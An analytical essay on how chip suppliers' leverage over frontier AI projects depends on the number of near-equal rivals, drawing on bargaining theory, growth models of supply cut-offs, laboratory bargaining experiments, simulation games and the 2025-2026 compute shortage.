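Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 6 for goods and non-financial services, and 1.78 for finance, where buyers find it harder to switch. As the hegemon's share approaches 100%, the price rises without limit. A country can therefore protect itself by diversifying a few crucial inputs while keeping most of its trade with the hegemon. Hirschman similarly advised small trading countries to limit the share of their trade with any one great power.

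By this reasoning, a second manufacturer of advanced chips with only 10% of the market would take away much of TSMC's leverage over a small buyer. The result applies less well to a frontier project, which is a large buyer. The calculation assumes that the target can switch suppliers without raising world prices, which is more plausible for a medium-sized country than for a company that wants hundreds of thousands of accelerators. If TSMC refused several projects at once, they would all compete for the same 10%. The calculation also assumes that buyers have time to rearrange their production, so the loss in the first few months could be much larger.

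Akimitsu reaches a related conclusion by looking at costs. If an input is only a small part of a product's cost, a rise in its price barely changes the total, so the main danger is losing the input altogether. A project could easily pay twice as much for a minor chemical used in chipmaking, but it might get no chips at all if nobody would sell the chemical.

Coercion can also weaken the coercer's leverage. In the basic model by Clayton and colleagues, countries expect the hegemon to threaten them, so each builds its own version of the service and stops using the hegemon's. They end up worse off than if nobody had used coercion. The hegemon does better if it commits in advance to limit its demands, because other countries are then willing to keep depending on it. A chip supplier with five near-equal customers has a similar problem. It can refuse one of them today and lose little, but the other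 four will notice, and they may start designing their own chips or paying for new factories elsewhere. The earlier example leaves out this later loss because it covers only a single batch of chips.

### Threatening projects one by one

*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton and colleagues, 2026) examines the choice between coercing a foreign company and coercing its government. If the United States wants to stop sales of Dutch lithography machines to China, for example, it can press ASML directly or press the Dutch government to restrict exports. In the model, a hegemon wants a smaller country's firms to give up a rival technology that works better the more firms use it.

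To illustrate the difference, suppose each firm earns 30 from the hegemon's input. It also earns 50 from the rival technology if every firm uses it, but only 20 if the others have stopped. The hegemon threatens to withhold its input from any firm that keeps using the rival technology. A firm that expects the others to comply will also comply, because it gives up 20 to keep 30. Their government, deciding for all of them, would refuse, because complying would mean giving up 50 per firm to keep 30.

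But the hegemon can threaten the government with a larger loss. Suppose that another industry relies entirely on the hegemon's input and earns 40 from it for each of these firms. The government now has to give up 50 to keep 70, so it complies. The hegemon can use its power over one industry to change what another does, which it couldn't do by threatening the firms separately.

Near-equal AI projects that negotiate separately are like the firms in the example. A supplier country could tell each project that the others are about to accept its terms, and much of the pressure to accept would come from the fear of being the only one without chips. A lone leader has no near-equal to worry about in this way. Near-equals can avoid this problem if one government bargains for all of them, though this exposes other industries in that government's country to threats. They could also avoid it by trusting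 each other to refuse. In the example, a firm that expected every other firm to refuse would refuse too, because the rival technology would still be worth 50 to it.

The model largely leaves out what the hegemon would lose by carrying out its threat. The hegemon sells its goods at a fixed world price, so if it refuses one firm, another buyer pays exactly as much. In the example of the batch of chips, this means the next-best user gets 100. This assumption fits a supplier with many near-equal customers fairly well, but it fits poorly when the supplier's only large customer is a project three years ahead of everyone else.

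### When suppliers need AI

Suppliers may also start to depend on AI companies as they use AI to design products and run factories. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative, Tom Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to make robots with their existing factories and machines. If only one company sells such AI, it can charge monopoly prices and might take most of the gains. If several companies compete, most of the gains might go to the Germans who own the factories.

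Under the Shapley value, too, a second seller strengthens the buyer's position. A factory gets half the gains when there is one AI seller and two thirds when there are two interchangeable ones. Competition could push the price of AI lower still, because a seller with enough computing power can run copies of the same model for many factories at once, and neither seller would want to lose a customer that costs so little to serve.

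An AI monopolist might not bargain equally well with every supplier. Threatening to help a competitor instead could work on a car-parts maker or a memory maker, but not on ASML, which has no competitor for its most advanced machines. One indispensable AI seller and one indispensable machine maker would again split the gains from a deal about equally.

ASML or TSMC could also wait to buy AI from another project. Suppose that the leader's AI would save TSMC 10 a month. If the next project will offer equally good AI in four months, TSMC gives up 40 by turning down the leader and waiting. If the next project is three years behind, waiting costs 360. Near-equal projects therefore make a supplier less dependent on both the leader's orders and the leader's AI.

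Suppliers may even have a reason to keep the race close. Davidson suggests that a leading company could secure a monopoly by buying up most of the world's AI computing power. A supplier that always sells to the highest bidder might help create a monopoly that it later has to buy AI from. In the original example, selling the batch to the runner-up for 90 instead of to the leader for 100 costs the supplier 10, which is worthwhile if having a second AI seller saves it more than 10 on AI. But other companies that use AI would also benefit from the competition without paying for it, so a small supplier would probably take the 100 and hope that someone else kept the runner-up going.

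The leader could use a period of monopoly to become less dependent on suppliers. Davidson considers whether one company could acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson thought growth this fast was unlikely immediately after AI reaches human level, and estimated that physical capital would then take about a year to double. He later added that a burst of software progress beforehand would make faster growth more plausible. At one doubling a year, a three-year lead would turn $1 trillion into $8 trillion. That is about 2% of the world's present total, far too little to overtake everyone else, but it could pay for many chip factories. The company's suppliers might therefore lose their leverage long before it dominated the world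 economy, if it also learned to run those factories without them.

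## Growth models of what a cut-off achieves

The bargaining examples give a batch of chips a fixed value, but in a race, a project's loss from going without chips depends on how fast it and its rivals are improving. The simplest growth models assume that every project improves at a steady rate. With round numbers, these models can illustrate, but not forecast, how long a cut-off might delay a capability and how long the leader would stay ahead.

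### The most that cutting off the leader can delay

Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a time g, and a supplier cuts off the leader today while every other project carries on as planned. The runner-up will reach each new capability g later than the leader would have, so the cut-off delays the world's best AI by at most g. If the lead is four months, a capability due in January arrives by May at the latest, whereas a three-year lead allows a delay of up to three years.

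Harsher measures don't raise this limit. Even if someone destroyed all the leader's data centres, the runner-up would still arrive at T + g.

The limit depends on the runner-up keeping to its schedule, which it may not do if it has been copying the leader. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to match a capability some model already has falls about 60-fold a year, which is much faster than most estimates of software progress. If copying explains part of the difference, a runner-up can move quickly until it reaches the point where the leader stopped. After that it has nobody to copy and may slow down, so the delay could be longer than g.

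### How long the leader stays in front

A project that gets no new chips can still improve its software. Let a be the amount that better software adds each year to the natural logarithm of effective compute, and let c be the amount that new chips add. We use logarithms so that the two contributions can be added. If software and new chips each triple effective compute every year, it grows ninefold a year, and a and c both equal ln 3, or about 1.1.

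On the day of the refusal, the runner-up is behind by (a + c)g. From then on the leader gains a per year and the runner-up gains a + c, so the gap shrinks by c per year. The runner-up overtakes the leader after

(a + c)g / c = g(1 + a/c)

With threefold growth from each source, the leader stays in front for twice the length of its original lead. A leader that was four months ahead stays in front for eight months, and one that was three years ahead stays in front for six years.

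Threefold a year is a fair round number for chip growth, since Epoch AI's *AI chip production* finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold for software, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold for software, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table keeps chip growth at threefold and varies software growth for every project.

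| Yearly software improvement | A 4-month lead lasts | A 3-year lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.5 months | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 6 years |
| 10-fold | 12.4 months | 9.3 years |
| 50-fold | 18.2 months | 13.7 years |

Faster software progress makes a lead last longer because the refusal affects only the chips.

The delay also builds up gradually. With threefold growth from each source, the leader takes four months to reach a capability that was two months away, a delay of two months. A capability that was four months away takes the leader eight months, and a runner-up four months behind would reach it at the same time. Anything further off arrives four months late, because the runner-up gets there first. A government that refuses chips because a dangerous capability is only weeks away will therefore gain only weeks, however long the lead is.

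A temporary refusal sets the leader back by about half the length of the refusal. If a leader with a four-month lead misses six months of chips and deliveries then resume at their old rate of growth, it loses three months of progress and is still one month ahead. It would lose less if the supplier also delivered the missing chips later.

### Taking away installed chips

Suppose someone also removes 90% of the leader's installed computing power. Its effective compute falls to a tenth, which sets it back about a year at ninefold annual growth. A leader that was four months ahead is immediately more than eight months behind. A leader that was three years ahead is still almost two years ahead, and if it gets no new chips, it stays ahead for another 3.9 years.

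Bringing the first leader level with the runner-up immediately would require removing just over half of its chips, while the second leader would have to lose all but one in 729. These figures assume that computing power and software can substitute for each other at any scale, which becomes doubtful when a project has almost no chips left. They also cover only what the project can train and run next, since it keeps the models it has already trained.

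### Can software improve without new chips?

The runner-up never overtakes if the leader's software alone improves faster than the runner-up's software and chips together. If rivals get threefold growth a year from software and another threefold from chips, the leader's software would have to improve more than ninefold a year on the chips it already has.

Automated research might make this possible. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, uses an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. If software was improving threefold a year, a threefold speed-up would raise that to 27-fold, so the leader would pull further ahead without new chips. This is the software explosion that Forethought describes.

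But this holds only if the leader remains the only project with automated research. Suppose the runner-up automates its own research once it reaches the level the leader had when the refusal began. Both projects' software then improves 27-fold a year, but only the runner-up gets new chips. It overtakes the leader after four times the original lead, which is 16 months for a four-month lead and 12 years for a three-year lead.

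There is also evidence that software progress needs chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from one old idea that gives larger gains as computing power grows. A project with a fixed stock of chips would miss that part of the progress.

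The experiments were small, and the paper extrapolates from them across about five orders of magnitude to the scale of recent models. Better training data may also account for much of the recent progress, and gains from data may not depend on scale in the same way.

Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when the model and its training data stay the same size. If a leader without new chips improves only at that rate, while its rivals keep their threefold growth from each source, a four-month lead lasts about five months and a three-year lead about 3.8 years. If its software stops improving, the lead lasts exactly g, its length at the cut-off. The formula's results of eight months and six years depend on the leader improving its software on old chips as fast as its rivals do on new ones, which seems optimistic unless it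 has automated its research.

### Where the leader's chips go

When a supplier refuses one of five equal buyers and sells that buyer's share to the other four, each of the four gets 25% more new chips but doesn't improve 25% faster. A project whose computing power would have tripled in a year, adding twice its present stock, instead adds two and a half times that stock and ends the year with 3.5 times what it started with. That puts it nearly four weeks ahead of its old schedule.

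However long the refusal lasts, the project's stock is never more than 25% larger than it would otherwise have been, a gain of about five weeks. If the runner-up is four months behind, the delay to the world's best AI falls from about 17 weeks to about 12, and the runner-up overtakes the leader in less than seven months instead of eight. If the runner-up is three years behind, overtaking the leader still takes about 5.8 years.

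Reallocation matters most when there are only two projects. If they buy equal amounts and the supplier redirects the leader's whole share to the runner-up, the runner-up's new supply doubles. In the long run this moves the runner-up ahead by nearly four months, which cancels almost all of the delay from refusing to supply a leader that was four months ahead.

Actual buyers aren't equal, and many aren't frontier projects. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half. If a refused project had been taking a tenth of new chips and the supplier divided them among all other buyers in proportion to their existing shares, each would get about 11% more. A runner-up would gain at most two and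 a half weeks from this. A supplier that wanted to help a particular rival could give it much more.

All of this assumes that chips are scarce. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, explains that manufacturers can't quickly make more because a new factory takes two to four years to build. It describes Nvidia moving manufacturing capacity from chips meant for China to newer ones that American companies had ordered. If the supplier had spare capacity, refusing the leader wouldn't give the other projects more chips.

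### When the supplier refuses everyone

If a shared supplier refuses every project, the delay is no longer limited to g, because the runner-up can't keep to its schedule either. If all the projects keep their installed chips and improve only their software, a capability that was s years away takes s(1 + c/a) years. The delay therefore keeps growing for as long as the refusal lasts. If chips and software had each been contributing threefold growth, a capability due in one year would take two, and one due in five years would take ten.

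A general refusal also protects the leader's position. The runner-up has to catch up through software alone, so it needs eight months instead of four to reach the leader's present level. A leader would therefore much rather the supplier refused everyone than be the only one without chips, and might even support a general halt.

The limit applies again if some project has its own source of chips. In the earlier example, five projects depend on TSMC, and a sixth, which is two years behind the leader, does not depend on it. The sixth overtakes the others after four years. A capability that was one year away arrives after two years, because the leader reaches it with the chips it already has. Only capabilities that were at least two years away are delayed by the full two years.

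A general refusal would have a larger effect if software progress depends on chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studies the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate.

One paper's growth model assumes that researchers need computing power for experiments to find better algorithms. Under that assumption, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in task length. In one scenario, with a milder slowdown than a complete refusal would cause, AI that can do month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The paper describes the scenario as mainly illustrative, and the result wouldn't hold if AI could keep improving its own software without more chips.

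### One country against the rest of the world

A country that loses its foreign suppliers can build its own factories as well as improve its software. In a post for Forethought, Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could outgrow the rest of the world economically. His answer also shows when such a country could survive a trade cut-off.

Two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all human work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. In his model, output follows

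Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one economy starts at twice the size of another and grows at 4% a year while the other grows at 2%. After 20 years it is six times as large, and after 24 years it is 26 times as large. The equation gives it infinite output in year 25, so it can only describe growth before physical limits set in. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

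Trade changes which economy has the advantage. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but if the other countries trade with one another, they form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than 50% of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks an AI leader might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

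A leader above the threshold can lose all its foreign trade and still come out in front, while a leader below it can fall behind if the rest of the world stops trading with it. Davidson accepts that the loss would be large at first, since no country can make advanced chips alone. He imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months.

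This works only if both sides lose the same proportion. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output, and its output falls by two-thirds while everyone else's falls by half. The two sides are then equal, and if the others lose less than half, the leader drops below the threshold. A large economy that depends on ASML and TSMC could therefore be more vulnerable than its size suggests. Davidson thinks such an economy would more likely reduce its dependence gradually, or use its strong position to negotiate a trade deal that still let it outgrow the others.

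He takes the objection about copying more seriously. The leader has to discover new technology, but other countries can study its products, steal its methods by spying, or train their own models on the answers its AI gives to paying customers.

In his view, OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. To prevent copying, a government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is most likely to try, by extending the existing controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

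Members of a coalition that excludes others might worry about being excluded later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners can exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later exclude the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear, but the fear gives countries a reason to hesitate before joining an embargo against a leader.

A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world, though Davidson considers it surprisingly plausible. It would have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. In the earlier example, a company with $1 trillion of capital and nine months to spare had to double its capital every month. With a four-month lead it would have to do so every two weeks, and with a three-year lead about every four months. Near-equal rivals therefore make it much less likely that one company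 could outgrow the world.

A company might guard its technology better than a country could, because it can decide as a single organisation which deals to make. But governments would have strong security reasons to stop it.

### When a lead becomes permanent

The overtaking formula assumes that a leader and its rivals keep growing at fixed rates. Sytsma examines what happens when being ahead helps the leader grow faster. His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and measures the gaps between them in logarithms, so a gap of zero means that they are equal. T is the gap in the quality of their AI, D is the gap in how widely they use it, H is the gap in hardware, and Y is the gap in income. Once any temporary head start has ended, the gaps change at these rates:

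dT/dt = λT·T + β·min(D, H)

dD/dt = ρ·T + λD·D − τ·max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = μ·Y + λH·H

Here λT, λD and λH are constants that show whether each gap closes or widens by itself. A value of −0.14 means that copying and other forces halve the gap about every five years. A positive λT means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, as in an intelligence explosion. The other constants connect the gaps:

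- β is how much the leader learns from using its AI.
- ρ is how much better AI increases its use.
- τ is how strongly a hardware shortage holds that use back.
- μ is how much extra income increases the growth of hardware.

If hardware is plentiful, the lead fades only when λT + λD is negative and λT·λD is greater than β·ρ. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so each gap would close by itself, and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.25, their product is 0.0625 and the lead grows, because wider use improves the AI and better AI leads to wider use. Sytsma calls a lead that keeps growing a decisive economic advantage, and it doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

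A hardware shortage limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but it can also keep the follower behind, because the richer leader can afford more of the scarce hardware. If investment responds quickly and the technology gap would otherwise close, the lead grows when

β·μ > λT(λH + μ)

In one of Sytsma's examples, λT and λH are −0.2, β is 0.9 and μ is 0.1. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows. With the other values unchanged, μ would have to fall below about 0.036 for the lead to fade, so suppliers would have to weaken the link between the leader's income and its hardware by almost two thirds. A smaller reduction would only slow the leader down.

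Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of three months to two years. The lead eventually faded in only about a fifth of them. A longer head start hardly changed that proportion but made extreme outcomes more common. When investment responded quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year one.

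These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. He drew λT evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs had a positive value, which is enough to make the lead grow. He based the upper end on the same estimate of automated research, and assumed that a quarter of the resulting speed-up would stay out of the follower's reach. If the follower could copy more of the speed-up, fewer leads would become permanent.

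He also tested what he calls full-stack denial, which combines controls on advanced chips with measures that stop the leader from turning its income into hardware. It begins once the leader's income is five times the follower's. The table covers the runs that would have reached a 100-fold gap without denial, and the delays are for the runs that still reached it.

| Strength of denial | Avoided, if λT is positive | Average delay | Avoided, if λT is negative | Average delay |
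|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3% | 0.4 years | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Medium | 6% | 0.9 years | 68% | 4.9 years |
| Strong | 12% | 1.3 years | 93% | 6.9 years |

Denial works better if it starts earlier. When λT is positive, strong denial prevents the 100-fold gap in about a quarter of runs if it begins while the leader's advantage is still small. The results for negative λT are less certain because they come from only about 80 runs.

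Even the strong version reduces μ by only 30%, far short of a complete refusal. The poor results for denial also follow largely from the model's assumption that hardware has no direct effect on research. Under that assumption, when λT is positive, the leader's AI keeps improving itself almost regardless of how many chips it has. If research needs a growing supply of computing power, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes, then denying chips would reduce λT much more than Sytsma allows. Because his model has only two blocs, it can't show what happens when a third project takes the chips denied to the leader or replaces it as leader.

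## Laboratory bargaining experiments and simulation games

If the bargaining models are right, a supplier should be able to demand more when a second project wants the same chips. Economists and sociologists have tested predictions like this by giving people money to divide and changing how many rivals they have. The participants did not trade chips or race to build anything, so the results can suggest how much a supplier could demand and how much it would lose by refusing a customer, but not whether the refusal would delay a capability.

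### Nine buyers and one seller

In *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) compared two-person bargaining with a market. The two people played an ultimatum game, in which one proposed how to split a sum and both got nothing if the other refused. In the market, nine buyers made offers to one seller, who could deal only with the highest bidder.

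Someone who cares only about money would take a cent rather than nothing, so the proposer in an ultimatum game should keep almost everything. In the market, the buyers should outbid one another until the seller gets almost everything. The market reached that outcome in all four cities, but the two-person games didn't match the prediction in any of them. The splits were less extreme, and a substantial number of pairs failed to agree.

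Costa-Gomes and Zauner, in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, reanalysed the results to find out why people turned down money. They concluded that, on average, responders in every country disliked the proposer earning money.

A supplier's position with a lone leader resembles the two-person bargaining game. If the comparison holds, some supply cut-offs could happen by accident, because one side asks for too much and the other would rather lose the deal than accept. This is less likely with many buyers, since one of them will usually take the offer.

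### Adding one rival at a time

Going from one buyer to nine is a large jump, and an AI supplier may have only two or three frontier customers. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008), in *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, added rivals in smaller steps. They recruited 238 students in Zurich to play 20 rounds of a game about dividing 100 units of money. Each student kept the same role but played with randomly chosen, anonymous partners in each round.

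Some students played the ordinary ultimatum game. In two other versions, one proposer made a single offer to two or five responders, and if several accepted, the computer chose one of them at random. In the last version, two proposers made offers to one responder, who could take either offer or neither.

In this game, a supplier with one batch of chips could either name its terms and see which project accepts, or let the projects make offers. For both roles, the table gives the supplier's average share of the deals that participants accepted in the experiment's last round. The final column gives the Shapley values from the earlier bargaining examples.

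| Projects competing for one batch | Supplier makes the offer | Projects make the offers | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59 | 41 | 50 |
| Two | 81 | 78 | 67 |
| Five | 86 | Not tested | 83 |

With one project, whoever makes the offer has an advantage of 18 units. With two projects, the supplier gets about four fifths whoever makes the offer. This is more than the Shapley value but less than the 98 or more units that fully selfish and rational bidders would have to give it.

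Most of the effect comes from the first rival. With the supplier as proposer and the projects as responders, adding a second responder raised the supplier's share by 22 units, while adding three more raised it by only another five. The difference between two and five responders was clear over all 20 rounds, but in the last round it was too small to rule out chance. An AI supplier may therefore gain much more leverage from the first near-peer it could sell to instead of the leader than from the next three.

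Each version had only four to six independent groups of players, so the exact shares are uncertain. Players also took time to reach them. A responder with one rival averaged 25.5 units from an accepted offer over all 20 rounds, but only 18.8 in the last round. In the ordinary ultimatum game, offers barely changed. People seem to learn how much they can demand when the other side has a rival, so the first deals in a newly close race might be less one-sided than later ones.

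### Why people stop refusing

If people cared only about money, adding responders would change nothing, because a single responder would already accept almost any offer. Fischbacher and colleagues explain the drop in offers with a model in which some people dislike being worse off than others. Suppose a responder loses α units of satisfaction for every unit by which the proposer is ahead. She is better off accepting a share s, below 50, when

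s − α(100 − 2s) > 0

which means when s is above 100α / (1 + 2α). If α is 0.5, she refuses anything below 25. If α is 1, she refuses anything below about 33.

Now suppose a second responder is certain to accept. If the first responder refuses, the proposer still gets most of the money and the second responder gets the rest, so refusing no longer produces equality. In the model, the first responder then does better by accepting any positive offer, however much she dislikes unequal splits.

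The students behaved much like this. In the ordinary ultimatum game, every responder refused offers below 10, but between 50% and 78% did when they had rivals. Refusals also become less effective as the number of responders grows. If half the responders would refuse an offer whatever the others did, the chance that everyone refuses is 50% with one responder, 25% with two and about 3% with five.

AI projects may face the same problem when a supplier demands inspections or a share of their revenue. A lone leader can refuse and leave the supplier without a deal, but if a project with a near-equal rival refuses, the chips go to the rival. That gives the project a reason to accept terms it finds unfair.

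With estimates of people's dislike of inequality from earlier experiments, the model predicted an average accepted offer of 43.4 with one responder and 17.0 with two. The actual averages in the last round were 41.1 and 18.8. The match with one responder isn't surprising, since the estimates came from other ultimatum games. The two-responder case is a better test, although the model allows several outcomes there and the prediction uses the one with the highest offers.

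The fairness model is less accurate when proposers compete, because it predicts that they will offer the responder almost everything. Fischbacher and colleagues argue that people also make mistakes; for example, a responder occasionally accepts the lower offer. A proposer who expects a rival to offer about 75 has no reason to offer 98. The most profitable offers when proposers competed were 65 and 70.

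In the last round, the winning proposer still kept 22 of 100 units. If competing AI projects also keep some of the value of their chips, a supplier can raise its price and still have something to threaten them with.

### Who can be left out

In the 1970s, the sociologists Karen Cook and Richard Emerson began running network experiments to test their theory of power and dependence. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews these experiments and later ones.

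In 1978, Cook and Emerson gave everyone in a network the same number of possible partners but varied how much each deal was worth. When all the deals were equally valuable, the central person came to earn almost the same as the others. When deals with the central person were worth more, that person kept earning more. Having as many alternatives as everyone else didn't protect people whose alternatives were poor. Similarly, having other customers doesn't protect a supplier if those customers can pay much less than the leader.

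Cook, Emerson and two colleagues set up a five-person network in 1983, and most later experiments copied their design. Each participant keeps one position in the network and exchanges offers with neighbours until they agree or run out of time. Participants can usually make only one deal per round, so someone may be left with nothing. In the 1983 version, players had limited information, which made it harder to aim for equal splits.

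A row of three projects and two suppliers shows why the risk of being left out matters. Suppose project A can buy only from supplier 1, project C only from supplier 2, and project B, in the middle, from either. Each supplier has one batch, so one of the three projects must go without. Supplier 1 can always turn to A, and supplier 2 to C, so B's second supplier gives it much less bargaining power than it would if A and C weren't there.

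Cook and Toshio Yamagishi later proposed that two parties settle where they depend on each other equally, so that each would lose the same amount by switching to its best alternative. Suppose a supplier and a project are dividing 100, and the supplier could get 40 elsewhere while the project could get nothing. The supplier then gets 70 and the project 30, so each gains 30 from the deal. With two identical projects and only one batch to sell, the supplier could get the same price from either and would lose nothing by switching. For dependence to be equal, the project that buys the batch must also have nothing to lose, so the supplier gets all 100.

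In a 1993 experiment, Yamagishi and Cook found that people in strong positions earned more, as the theory predicts. It has been less successful at predicting exact shares, and came ninth when David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008. The top-ranked theory assumes that people resist a poor offer less when they are more likely to be left out. Willer helped develop that theory, so the ranking isn't entirely independent, but the theory also agrees with what happened in Zurich.

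Weak parties sometimes combine, as Emerson expected. In 1984, Cook and Mary Gillmore let the two weaker people in a network of three form a coalition against the stronger one. They often did, and the coalition and the stronger person then split the profits almost equally. This is close to the 50 that two projects would get in the Shapley example if they negotiated together. Coalitions were more likely when the imbalance was greater. But neither of the weaker participants gained a lasting advantage when the other earned nothing, whereas close rivals in an AI race would.

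Most of these experiments allow each person only one deal per round, so they represent a supplier with too few chips for everyone fairly well, but not a market with plenty. Neuhofer and colleagues note that few of the theories make predictions for a market with plenty. Willer and two colleagues found that, even when deals are limited, powerful positions can weaken as a network becomes denser, so a supplier would have less power if its customers could also buy from many others.

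### Loyalty and promises

Lawler and Yoon's *Commitment in exchange relations* uses three laboratory experiments to test a theory of why people sometimes stay with a partner when they could do better elsewhere. The theory predicts that partners who have roughly equal power and depend heavily on each other will trade more, come to feel good about it, and see themselves as a unit. They may then turn down attractive alternatives, give each other small gifts, and invest in joint projects.

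A chip maker with one enormous customer that can't buy elsewhere fits this description better than a chip maker with five customers competing for its attention. Having several near-equal customers might therefore make it easier for a supplier to refuse one of them, for personal as well as financial reasons, because its relationship with each is weaker. The theory is about individuals, though, and a company's board may overrule managers who feel loyal to a customer.

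Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999), in *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, compared negotiated deals with exchanges in which each side does favours without agreeing on a return. They predicted that people with better alternatives would use their power less when exchanging favours than when negotiating, and their experiment partly supported the prediction. A cloud company and an AI project that share engineers and help each other might therefore bargain less harshly than two firms that negotiate every shipment.

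Most bargaining experiments also make agreements binding, so people receive the split they agree on. This is realistic when a supplier is asking for money. *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998) notes that competitive markets in the laboratory usually reach the predicted price within a few rounds, even if one side gets all the gains.

Promises about conduct are harder to enforce. Fischbacher and colleagues point to experiments in which an employer offers a wage and the worker then chooses how hard to work. In these experiments, competition between workers has little effect on wages, because an employer who pays badly gets poor work. An AI project that agrees to test its models for dangerous abilities could likewise do the minimum once its chips arrive. Competition between near-equal projects may therefore help a supplier get a safety agreement signed without helping it get careful testing.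 For that, the supplier would need inspectors, or would have to deliver the chips in stages and check the project's work before each delivery.

### Small stakes and a race that never moves

The Zurich students divided very small sums. The 100 units were worth 2.40 Swiss francs, or about $1.90, in the ordinary ultimatum game, so refusing an offer of 20 cost a responder about 40 cents. They were worth more in the versions with more players, but less than $6. Fischbacher and colleagues say that concerns about fairness also affect behaviour when the stakes are fairly high. But a company that would lose billions of dollars by refusing chips has a much stronger reason than a student to accept terms it resents.

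Each round also started afresh, so a responder who got nothing in round 5 was in the same position in round 6, with a new partner who didn't know the earlier result. In an AI race, the project that gets the chips this year will be stronger next year, and the one that doesn't may stop being a near-peer. A supplier that keeps favouring one customer could therefore lose its leverage, because it may eventually have nobody else at the frontier to sell to.

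The experiments also had no government, so players couldn't ban a deal, seize someone's earnings or order a supplier to sell. The proposer with several responders couldn't single one out, because the computer chose among those who accepted. They are therefore better evidence about the terms a supplier can get than about an embargo against a particular project.

### Games about an AI race

Simulation games can include governments and a growing lead, but they lack the control of an experiment. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams play governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years. Players often negotiated international agreements and then had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity mattered a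 great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These games didn't test how the number of contenders affects supply leverage, because nobody varied that number while keeping the rest of the game the same. Forty-three games would be a small sample even for a controlled comparison, since one persuasive player or one crisis can change the result.

The designers' rules also largely determine what a cut-off can achieve. Refusing to supply a team will look powerful if the team stops advancing without new chips, and weak if it can keep improving its software. A game can show whether players notice that a project is pulling ahead, whether they threaten its suppliers, and whether the suppliers stay united when the leader offers one of them a better deal, though it can't show whether a real team could keep advancing without new chips.

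A more direct test would run the same scenario many times, with the second-place project four months behind in half the games and three years behind in the other half. A separate team would need to play the chip supplier and have income to protect, because otherwise it would lose nothing by refusing a customer.

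## The market for AI computing power in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, chip makers and cloud companies couldn't supply all the computing power that AI companies wanted, so they had to choose between customers who were close rivals. Their choices and the AI companies' responses are evidence of how real firms act with billions of dollars at stake. But there is no comparable shortage in which one project was three years ahead of the rest. Much of the detail also comes from one buyer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had to disclose its main supply contracts before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

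### How close the leaders are

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models released years apart. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder counts 17 changes at the top since February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4.

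The median stay at the top, about seven weeks, may understate a company's lead because the company can overtake its own model. If it does so after seven weeks and a rival needs another seven to match the first model, the company's lead was 14 weeks, which would still make this a near-peer race.

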